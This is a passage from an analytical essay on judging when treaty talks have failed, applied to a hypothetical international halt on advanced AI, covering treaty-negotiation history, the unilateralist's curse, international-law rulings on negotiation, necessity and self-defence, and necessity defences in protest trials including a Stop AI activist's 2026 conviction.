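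The prospect of a lasting deal can itself delay agreement. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon models negotiation in two phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then face a repeated temptation to cheat on it. Theorists had long argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other far into the future, because a cheat has more to lose. Fearon agrees that this helps with enforcement, but argues that a state that will have to live with the terms for decades also has more reason to hold out for better ones. A halt to advanced AI would be about as consequential a deal as two countries could make, so this model would predict slow progress even if both wanted a halt.

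### How long real treaties took

Arms control and environmental diplomacy give a rough idea of how fast treaty talks normally move. The table dates each negotiation from the start of formal talks or the first full draft. The choice of low points is a matter of judgement.

| Talks | Began | When they looked dead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | October 1958 | Soviet tests resumed in September 1961; the Geneva conference broke up in January 1962 | Signed August 1963 |
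| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | Deadlock over plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, until late 1966 | Signed July 1968 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | Soviet insistence on a joint ban with chemical weapons, until March 1971 | Signed April 1972 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | Deadlock over inspections, until 1987 | Signed January 1993 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | January 1982 | March 1985, when states could agree only on a framework without limits | Signed September 1987 |
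| Comprehensive ban on nuclear tests | January 1994 | August 1996, when India blocked the text | Signed September 1996; still not in force |
| Treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons | March 1995 (mandate) | Most of the time since | No treaty |

Most of these talks took between three and six years, the chemical weapons talks took about thirteen, and the fissile-material treaty has gone more than thirty years without serious negotiations. An adviser who declared the test-ban talks dead in January 1962 would have been proved wrong within twenty months, while the same judgment about the fissile-material treaty in 1999 would have been right so far.

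Stalled talks that later succeeded usually did so after a change in scope, forum or evidence, and seldom because everyone accepted the original proposal. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped underground tests from their nuclear test ban because they couldn't agree on how to inspect for them. The biological weapons treaty became possible once the Soviet Union stopped insisting that it cover chemical weapons too. When India blocked the comprehensive test ban at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt texts by vote. The ozone talks revived after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Pakistan has blocked the fissile-material talks at the Conference on Disarmament for years, and no narrower text or other forum has overcome its objection.

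This suggests a better test than counting years. Anyone who claims that talks have failed should be able to name the obstacle and explain why a narrower agreement, a different forum or new evidence wouldn't remove it. But this only tests whether an agreement is possible, and a narrower agreement may not be enough. After the 1963 partial test ban, the nuclear powers kept testing underground, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. If an AI agreement left out whatever was hardest to inspect, a government that feared losing control of AI might reasonably say that the danger remained.

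How long a treaty took also depends on when one starts counting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took either three years or, counting from Ireland's 1958 proposal for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, ten. The chemical weapons treaty took thirteen years, or about twenty-four counting from 1968, when the subject was already on the agenda. Canadian parliamentary testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca describes a similar pattern for a treaty on the conventional arms trade, with first discussions around 2000 to 2002, ten more years of work, and intensive negotiation in 2012 and 2013. An observer counting from the first discussions would have seen a decade of apparent failure before the talks that produced the treaty. The government in the opening case, whose two years of talks have produced a hotline, is probably still at that early stage.

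Trade negotiations are much more numerous, so they give a more reliable average length. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, found that negotiations for 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 lasted 28 months on average. Talks took longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. They also list the worldwide rounds of trade talks since 1947. The quickest took four months with 13 participants, and the Uruguay round took 91 months with 123. The Doha round began in 2001, and no end was in sight when they wrote in 2012.

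These patterns give some reason to expect a deal between the United States and China sooner than a treaty among all states. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 multilateral agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects went faster. If this holds for AI, talks might take longer when the United Nations makes the first proposal than when a state does, at least where governments think of AI as a security matter.

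### The talks that nobody counts

All 88 negotiations in Moser and Rose's sample ended in a signed agreement, because they drew the sample from agreements that governments had reported to the World Trade Organization. Their average of 28 months therefore measures how long successful talks take, and a government can't use it to estimate how likely its own talks are to succeed. The problem is general because official registers record when and where treaties were signed, while abandoned talks often just stop. Faure (2012), in *Unfinished Business*, begins by observing that most studies of international negotiation examine successful talks.

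To count failures as well as successes, Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, searched press releases, news reports, archived government web pages and leaked diplomatic cables for every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. Of 68 attempts, 46 per cent failed. An earlier study of the same two countries, *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020), found failure rates of 50 per cent for trade agreements and 33 per cent for investment treaties. If a rate of 46 per cent also applied to the negotiations behind Moser and Rose's sample, about 75 failed attempts would be missing from it. Konken's count leaves out ideas that never reached a formal round of talks, and she considers their full number unknowable.

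Failed talks in her data lasted about three years on average, against less than two for the others. That is some evidence that long talks are less likely to succeed. But the failed talks also had about ten parties on average and the others about three, and large groups are slow anyway. Individual cases can look almost identical until the end. Canada negotiated with South Korea for 103 months over 11 rounds and reached an agreement. It negotiated with four Central American countries for 113 months over 12 rounds, then gave up to pursue a deal with Honduras alone.

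Konken coded talks as failed if the parties hadn't met for 18 months and had given no sign that they would meet in the next 12. Eighteen months was the median length of a negotiation, and in nearly every known success no gap between rounds was longer. The exception was Canada's agreement with the European Free Trade Association, whose negotiations paused for six years from 2000 and concluded in 2007. The rule works well for sorting old cases, and a government could also use it as a warning sign, because a gap longer than almost any that successful talks have survived should lower its confidence more than an ordinary quiet year. But such a gap would not show that talks had failed in the sense that last resort requires, because Konken deliberately counted stalled talks as failures too.

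Konken's main example shows how much can happen after talks are coded. Canada and India held trade talks between 2009 and 2017 that ended without an agreement. Business Standard (2025) reports that the two countries formally relaunched the talks in March 2022, but that they stalled again after a diplomatic dispute over the June 2023 killing of a Sikh separatist. It also reports that ministers later agreed to start once more. According to IISD's *Canada and India Relaunch Investment Treaty Talks*, the two prime ministers launched them again in March 2026. There was still no comprehensive agreement after seventeen years, so one could describe the talks as twice revived or as twice failed. For trade, the distinction hardly matters, since nobody has to decide by a fixed date. Konken also finds that changes of leader did much to end talks, but a change of leader can restart them too.

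The arms-control list above has the opposite weakness to a register of treaties. It includes the talks people remember, which are the ones that succeeded after looking hopeless. *Unfinished Business* includes the Biological Weapons Convention among its case studies of failure, probably because of the talks on inspecting compliance, which ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. One treaty can therefore supply both a success and a failure, depending on which talks the writer chooses, and such a list is a poor basis for estimating a success rate.

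### Treaty time and AI time

If talks have a 20 per cent chance of reaching agreement each year, as in the example about silence, they take five years on average, roughly as long as the partial test ban and the Montreal Protocol took. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the danger is expected, for example in 2028, within a decade, or around 2047, the year by which experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of human-level AI.

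If the government still starts with a 60 per cent belief that the talks are live, the chance that they succeed before the danger arrives is about 22 per cent when the danger is two years away, 54 per cent when it is ten years away and 59 per cent when it is twenty-one years away. Moving the forecast from 2028 to 2036 therefore more than doubles the talks' prospects, while moving it from 2036 to 2047 hardly changes them, because by then the main worry is that the talks were never live. People who disagree about whether AI will match humans in the 2030s or the 2040s could largely agree about the talks, but they would find it harder to agree with those who expect the danger within two or three years.

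The length of past negotiations may also be a poor guide to how fast governments can act in a hurry. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol itself ran only from December 1986 to September 1987, once states took the danger seriously. The partial test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted international inspections, which might otherwise have looked expensive or intrusive, because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear weapons. If that is right, the chance of an AI agreement depends heavily on whether governments come to agree that AI is dangerous, and it could rise quickly after a frightening incident or stay low until it was too late to act.

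The terms on offer also affect how long talks take. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found in a random sample of agreements that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. This fits Fearon's model, because states have less reason to hold out over terms that will soon expire, though it may also be that states choose short terms for easy subjects. Finke recommends that an AI limit last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. A government that has asked only for a permanent halt has therefore not tried the version that would probably be quickest to agree. Finke acknowledges the risk that developers who expect a fixed-term limit to lapse could spend the time preparing to race afterwards.

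Estimates of closure, *d* in the waiting rule, can become outdated faster than treaty talks progress. Finke reports that leading American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He also reports that the quickest construction of a major AI data centre took around four months, and that the quickest planned at the gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a large power station, would take twelve. On those figures, a government's assessment of its rival could be wrong within one round of talks. This could weaken the adviser's case as well as strengthen it, because a window that seems about to close on last year's figures may stay open longer.

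### Ten judges of the same talks

The discussion so far has assumed that a single government decides whether talks have failed. In practice, several states, and perhaps some private groups, could take decisive action. Each can make its own judgement, so action could follow even if only one of them concludes that talks have failed.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse is that when many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overrates the step tends to take it. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. In the paper's model, each actor wants the common good and estimates the value of the step with some random error. If a harmful step has probability *p* of looking good to any one actor, the probability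 that it looks good to at least one of *N* independent actors is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The formula applies directly to judging exhaustion. Suppose that talks are live and that ten independent judges each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring them dead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If any judge would act on its own verdict, this is also the chance that someone acts while the talks are still live. This can happen even if every judge is honest and has no bias towards force, and motives for announcing failure would make it more likely.

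A similar calculation applies to a single government that reviews the talks every year. If each review has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the talks have failed, the chance of at least one such error over ten years is again 40 per cent, and after an attack the government can't go back to the talks it had. Successive reviews by the same officials are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but the risk is still a reason not to decide the question afresh at each review.

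Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar historical case. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and at first he told no one. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by Bostrom and colleagues' account started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision to confide in others was a mistake overall.

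The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block a good step. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the examples of vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. If ten states must all accept a good agreement, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the agreement has about a 40 per cent chance of failing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't done so. A deadlock caused by one or two states is therefore weak evidence of what the rest would accept, and an agreement that lets willing states go ahead may still be possible. For AI, this helps only if the holdout isn't one of the countries with the most advanced projects.

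#### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways of following it.

Actors can pool their evidence and reasoning before deciding. A government that thought talks had failed would show others the refusals and intercepted messages that had convinced it, and sometimes that would settle the matter. But governments guard their intelligence closely, and the most important evidence may be what they are least willing to share.

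When actors can't confer, each can correct its own estimate of the value of acting. A bidder who understands auctions bids less than the prize seems to be worth. Similarly, a government can ask what it would believe if it learned that, of everyone able to act, it was the most pessimistic about the talks. In one worked example, the value of acting and the actors' errors both have a typical size of 1. A lone actor should then act whenever the value looks positive, one of two actors only if it looks higher than 0.54, and one of four only if it looks higher than 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations well in real cases, where values seldom come as single numbers.

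The remaining approach is to defer to the group in action while keeping one's own opinion, which "The Unilateralist's Curse" describes as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor might follow existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If a vote is impossible, it might act only if it thinks a majority would agree. The paper cites American microbiologists who paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference could agree on safety guidelines the following year.

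Among ten independent judges, even mild deference makes a false declaration of failure much less likely. Requiring a second judge to reach the same conclusion separately cuts the chance from 40 per cent to under 9, and requiring a majority of six cuts it to about three in a million.

It isn't obvious who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting it to those able to act may skew the result, because some actors will have decided long ago that the step was a bad idea and never acquired the means to take it. They also consider including everyone the step would affect. An attack on an AI project could start a war that killed people in countries with no say in it, so the case for a wide vote is strong here. But the project would also endanger everyone, and those countries might vote for action.

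#### Where the model falls short

The 40 per cent figure depends on the judges' errors being independent, but real governments share allies, analysts and newspapers. If all ten relied on the same report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a false verdict would be 5 per cent. The true figure lies between 5 and 40 per cent. Shared sources also weaken the remedy, because a second government that agrees after reading the same report adds almost no evidence. Anyone who cites allied agreement as proof that talks have failed should therefore be able to say what the allies knew independently.

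Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Many reforms and discoveries also began with someone who ignored prevailing opinion. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred too much for other reasons, so that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the admission as a reason to doubt the principle of conformity. But leaks and discoveries are a poor comparison for an attack, because most of them added to what people knew and others could still argue about what to do next.

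Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society already handles many such cases. International negotiation makes governments share information and compare estimates, so he finds it unlikely that one city would start a project to cool the planet over everyone else's objections. Other systems catch errors later. For example, a researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because years of trials follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. Decisive action against an AI project would also lack the later safeguard, since there are no trials between the judgement and the attack. If the action ended the talks, it would also remove the process that Armstrong relies on to correct such judgements.

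Requiring a second judge to agree before anyone acts also makes it more likely that a real failure of cooperation will be missed. Suppose cooperation has failed, and each of ten independent judges has a 20 per cent chance of recognising it. The chance that at least one does is about 89 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is about 62 per cent. If each judge has a 70 per cent chance, requiring a second opinion makes almost no difference. The requirement therefore does little harm when failure is easy to recognise, as it would be after a plain refusal of every offer, but it can do much more when the only sign is silence.

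## Court rulings and legal rules: when negotiations count as failed

Governments seldom let anyone else decide whether their diplomacy has failed, but courts have repeatedly had to rule on the question because many treaties let a state sue only after it has tried to negotiate. International law also limits what a state may do on its own during a dispute, and criminal courts sometimes have to decide whether a protester who broke the law had a lawful alternative.

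### Negotiation before a lawsuit

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It set out its test for failed negotiations most fully in *Georgia v. Russia* (2011). A state must first make a genuine attempt to negotiate about the subject of the dispute. It may then sue only once the talks have failed or become futile or deadlocked. Exchanging accusations and denials doesn't count as negotiation.

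Georgia had sued on 12 August 2008, as its short war with Russia was ending. It accused Russia of driving ethnic Georgians out of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, in breach of the international convention against racial discrimination. The Court found that the two states had been in dispute about racial discrimination only since 9 August, so Georgia had to show that it had tried to negotiate in the few days before it sued. Georgia pointed out that Russia's foreign minister had publicly dismissed dealing with Georgia's president. The Court replied that Georgia had never tried to open talks about racial discrimination, and it dismissed the case by ten votes to six. Five of the dissenting judges argued jointly that the majority was too formal and should have asked whether there was any reasonable hope of a settlement.

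Georgia lost because it had made no proposal that Russia could refuse, not because the period was short. In the *Mavrommatis* case of 1924, the ICJ's predecessor had held that a very short discussion can be enough if one side definitely refuses to give way. A government that had spent two years publicly accusing its rival of reckless AI development, without proposing anything, would have the same problem as Georgia.

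Belgium met the condition in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). It wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who had lived in Senegal since 1990. Victims accused him of mass torture. In the first half of 2006, Belgium sent Senegal a series of diplomatic notes and said that it regarded the exchange as the negotiation that the Convention against Torture required. Neither side changed its position. Belgium then proposed arbitration, as the convention also required, and waited more than two years before suing. The Court asked whether there was a reasonable probability that further negotiation would produce a settlement, and found that there was not. Belgium did not have to prove that a settlement was impossible in theory. The Court then ruled that Senegal had to prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal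 convicted him in 2016.

In *Ukraine v. Russia* (2019), Ukraine brought claims under the racial discrimination convention and a treaty against the financing of terrorism. The two countries had exchanged diplomatic notes on both subjects for about two years and met several times in Minsk, with little progress. The Court held that Ukraine had met the negotiation requirements of both treaties. Unlike Georgia, Ukraine could show a record of specific proposals and Russia's answers to them.

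These rulings come close to the reasonable-prospect reading of last resort, and they bear on whether a scheduled meeting defeats a claim of failure. In the *Aegean Sea* case of 1978, the ICJ said that it could hear a case even while the parties were still negotiating. The Court can allow this because suing doesn't end the talks. If it lets a state sue too early, the other state has to defend a lawsuit it might have avoided, but the two can still settle. A premature attack on an AI project would leave no such chance to correct the mistake.

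In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the Court held that good faith requires states under a duty to negotiate to make the talks meaningful, and that a state fails to do so if it insists on its own position without considering any change to it. By that standard, a government that offered its rival only a permanent halt, and refused to discuss a temporary one, would have trouble blaming the rival for the deadlock.

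### Acting alone without force

States often act before any court has ruled. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for doing so in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom.

Article 25 covers necessity, a plea that excuses a breach of international law. The breach must be "the only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. According to the Commission's commentary, a lawful alternative rules out the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient, and the alternatives include cooperation with other states and through international organisations. So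 a government that wanted to break a treaty to slow a rival's AI project would have to show that joint measures with its allies would not work either. If that government was also racing to build the same technology, the rival would argue that it had helped to create the peril.

The ICJ applied these conditions strictly in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work, saying that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wetlands upstream. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest but rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It found that the dangers were uncertain and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as dumping gravel into the river to stop the bed from eroding or purifying the water at greater expense. The ongoing negotiations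 between the two states also counted against the plea, because they might have changed the project and its deadlines without Hungary having to abandon it.

The Court said in its judgment that a peril far in the future can count as imminent once it is established as certain and inevitable. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will be fatal could rely on this. But the Court required more than a possibility, and experts disagree about whether the danger from AI exists at all. The Commission's commentary allows some uncertainty, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

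Taken literally, "the only way" would defeat almost every plea, since a government nearly always has some alternative. Arbitrators faced this problem after Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001 and the government broke its promises to foreign investors. Several tribunals rejected its plea of necessity, partly because it could have handled the crisis differently, but another excused its conduct during about seventeen months of the crisis. In 2010 a review committee annulled much of one award, *Enron v. Argentina*, because the tribunal had adopted an economist's opinion without deciding what "the only way" meant in law. The committee thought the tribunal should have considered, among other questions, whether a state must choose an alternative that is less likely to work. Philosophers who compare talks with force also disagree about that question.

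Countermeasures are easier to justify, but a state can take them only in response to another state's wrongful act. The responding state breaches one of its own obligations. If the rival had signed an agreement for an inspected halt and then turned the inspectors away, for example, the government could suspend a trade agreement with it. Under Article 52, the government would first have to call on the rival to comply, announce its plans and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to protect its rights without waiting. It would have to stop if the rival resumed compliance and the dispute was before a court that could bind them both, unless the rival was obstructing that court in bad faith. Article 50 rules out any countermeasure that involves the threat or use of force.

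Without a treaty limiting AI, it is less clear what wrongful act a government could respond to. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures against serious harm. If they are right, a state that lets its developers race is breaking the law, and its rivals might be entitled to take countermeasures. They admit that lawyers still debate what exactly the precautionary principle legally requires. The duty would also bind the complaining government, whose accusation would carry little weight until it regulated its own developers.

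#### Pressure during talks

The *Air Service Agreement* award (1978) dealt with countermeasures taken while negotiations were still possible. Pan Am, an American airline, wanted to fly from the US west coast to Paris, changing to a smaller aircraft in London. France said that the two countries' aviation agreement did not allow this, and French police surrounded one of the planes at a Paris airport and stopped the passengers from getting off. The United States then prepared to ban some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators found that American airlines had the right to change aircraft and that the planned ban was a lawful response. They declined to set a rule against countermeasures during negotiations, especially where the state taking them also offers a faster way to settle the dispute, as the United States had done by proposing arbitration. They also warned that countermeasures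 can escalate, and said that a countermeasure should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness" of the other side.

So a government can try various kinds of lawful pressure while talks continue, without first declaring that they have failed. This weakens the adviser's claim that only force remains.

Trade law contains a similar rule. Since 1989 an American law has restricted imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets don't protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its Appellate Body ruled that the United States could in principle restrict trade to protect turtles, but that it had applied the law unfairly. One reason was that it had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not made a comparable effort with the four that complained. The United States then opened talks with countries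 around the Indian Ocean and in south-east Asia and made its rules more flexible. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough, because otherwise any country in the talks could have vetoed the American measure by refusing to sign.

A state that has negotiated sincerely doesn't need the other side's consent before it acts. This is the best legal answer to the worry that a stubborn rival could keep talks going forever. But the measure in question was a ban on shrimp, and the United States had to keep negotiating while the ban was in force.

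### Force and the closing window

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with two exceptions. One is action authorised by the Security Council. Article 42 lets the Council use force when it considers that peaceful measures such as sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". This last-resort test can be met when peaceful measures would be futile, as well as when they have failed. The Council could probably apply the test to AI, since it can act against any threat to the peace and decided in 2014 that an Ebola epidemic was one. But the United States and China can both veto its resolutions, so it will not authorise an attack on an AI project in either country.

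The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also respond to an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamship that carried supplies to rebels in British-ruled Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River at night, seized the ship where it was moored on the American side, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", that warning the people on board would have been impractical or useless, and that its forces could not have waited for daylight. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the standard but argued that Britain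 had met it.

Under Webster's test, a state need not give a warning that would achieve nothing. But the test hardly ever permits an attack that a government has planned for months, because it requires that there be no moment for deliberation. A government that has held two years of talks and is weighing dates for a strike has plainly had time to deliberate.

The ICJ also looks at whether a state complained before it attacked. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the Court rejected the United States' claim that it had acted in self-defence when it destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. One reason was that the United States had often protested to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping but, as far as the evidence showed, never about military use of the platforms. This suggested that it had not thought it necessary to attack them.

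Some lawyers think the *Caroline* formula is too narrow for modern weapons, since a state that waits until an attack is under way may no longer be able to defend itself. They ask instead whether the state is facing its last window of opportunity. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of the group took this view. Under it, a state may act first if its opponent is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the state will lose the chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts now.

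Critics object that Article 51 refers to an attack that occurs. They also argue that the test is easy to abuse, because a window can close for reasons unrelated to an attack. If a rival is about to move its data centres underground, a government may soon lose its chance to destroy them, but the move doesn't show that the rival intends to attack anyone. The test would also let a weakly armed state strike earlier than a strong one, because the weaker state's window closes sooner. In a race between two countries, each could claim that its window for stopping the other was closing.

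Requiring a clear commitment to attack addresses much of this criticism. Without that requirement, the "last window" is an argument for preventive war, which most lawyers reject. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, international lawyers argued over how broadly the idea applies.

The commitment requirement is a serious obstacle in the case of AI because a developer that might lose control of its system is not attacking anyone. Just cause is doubtful for the same reason. The argument is a little stronger if the government fears that its rival will deliberately use superintelligence to dominate other countries, but building a powerful technology is weak evidence of a decision to attack with it. The adviser's plea to stop the project "while it still can" describes a shrinking opportunity to act, but no armed attack.

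### Protesters and the lawful alternative

Individuals have a different necessity defence. In American criminal law it excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. The details vary between courts, but defendants usually have to show that the harm was imminent, that breaking the law could be expected to prevent it, and that they had no legal alternative.

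Protesters often fail on the last of these. In December 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted that American taxes should stay out of El Salvador, where the United States was supporting the government in a civil war, and splashed fake blood around the room. In *United States v. Schoon*, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three of them. It ruled that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, meaning a protest that breaks a law other than the one the protesters object to. One of its reasons was that Congress could always change its mind. On this view, protesters have not exhausted their legal alternatives as long as the legislature could reduce the harm.

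This is close to the sequential reading of last resort, and Walzer's objection to that reading applies here. Congress can have the power to act without having a realistic chance of doing so within ten weeks. But the ruling also reflects a view about who should decide, since the court did not want a jury to reopen a political argument that the protesters had lost. Governments that distrust each other have no shared legislature, so this reasoning fits them less well than it fits activists.

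Some state courts are more generous to defendants who claim necessity. In October 2016 Ken Ward and four other activists shut down oil pipelines in several states to draw attention to climate change. The trial judge in Ward's case barred all his evidence of necessity. The Washington Court of Appeals ruled in April 2019 that this had violated his constitutional right to present a defence, as Legal Newsline's *Environmental activist's conviction overturned* reports. In Washington, a defendant can put the question of legal alternatives to a jury by showing that he tried them, that he had no time to try them, or that a history of futile attempts had shown them to be useless. Ward had worked on environmental issues for about forty years. In 2021 the state's supreme court ruled similarly in the case of a pastor who had blocked trains in Spokane, reasoning that a legal alternative must have some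 prospect of being effective.

That standard almost matches the definition of exhaustion used here, but the Washington courts were deciding only whether a jury could hear the defence. They did not decide that Ward's lawful options had run out.

A judge may allow evidence of necessity at trial and still keep the jury from considering the defense. Five activists who blocked oil trains in Washington in 2014 called expert witnesses at their trial, but the judge then refused to let the jury consider necessity and, according to The Stranger's *Delta 5 Trial Update* (2016), told jurors to disregard the experts' testimony.

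The defence works best when the danger is close and the defendant can plainly stop it. On 1 October 2024, police ticketed three people who used their cars to shield a pro-Palestinian march in Minneapolis from traffic. Unicorn Riot's *Car Marshals Protecting Pro-Palestine Protest Acquitted in Minnesota Court* reports that a judge acquitted them, finding that they "had no legal alternative" and that breaking the law had directly prevented the harm. The case did not require anyone to predict what a legislature would do.

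California's courts are stricter than Washington's. Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, went onto a chicken farm and a duck farm with other activists, who removed animals they believed were suffering. Simpson (2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, describes the appeal ruling of 30 April 2026. The court held that necessity requires an emergency that threatens physical harm and leaves no legal alternative. Hsiung's group had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained its members well in advance, which undermined the claim that they were responding to an emergency. The court also noted that California law gives private citizens a way to report animal cruelty and have officials act on it, and that there was no evidence Hsiung had used it.

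Activists who take last resort seriously would spend months trying lawful options and recording what happened, and a court could then treat those months as planning, and therefore as proof that there was no emergency. Washington's approach avoids this problem by letting a defendant rely on a history of futile attempts.

The court did reverse two of Hsiung's three convictions. It held that he should have been allowed to tell the jury that he honestly believed necessity made his conduct legal, because that belief could disprove the specific intent those two crimes require. Both he and the state have since asked the California Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to Daily Journal's *Can you trespass to save a chicken*.

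### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Less than six weeks after the Hsiung ruling, a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI in a protest. She belongs to Stop AI, which uses non-violent protest to demand a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. The company called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

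Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer planned from the start to argue necessity. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that she also subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about the dangers of AI, but that the court had quashed the subpoena. When the trial opened, the judge had not yet decided whether to allow the necessity defence. Kaufmyn expected about ten days in court if he allowed it, and fewer otherwise.

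The jury did hear from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that developers should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees to keep building more capable systems, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. By contrast, the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI the same year kept Russell's testimony about extinction from the jury, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports, though that case was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

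In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge later dismissed, on free-speech grounds, the charge of interfering with a business. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on 14 August.

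It is less clear what the judge told the jury about necessity. NDTV quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Kaufmyn, as saying that the jury rejected her necessity defence, and IBTimes UK reports that the jury rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary. Both accounts imply that the judge let the jury consider the defence. But the prosecutor's statement doesn't mention necessity, and neither of Gazetteer SF's reports records the judge's ruling on it. Russell's appearance doesn't settle the question either, because the jury in the Washington train case heard experts and was then told to ignore them. Even so, the jury probably did consider Kaufmyn's defence.

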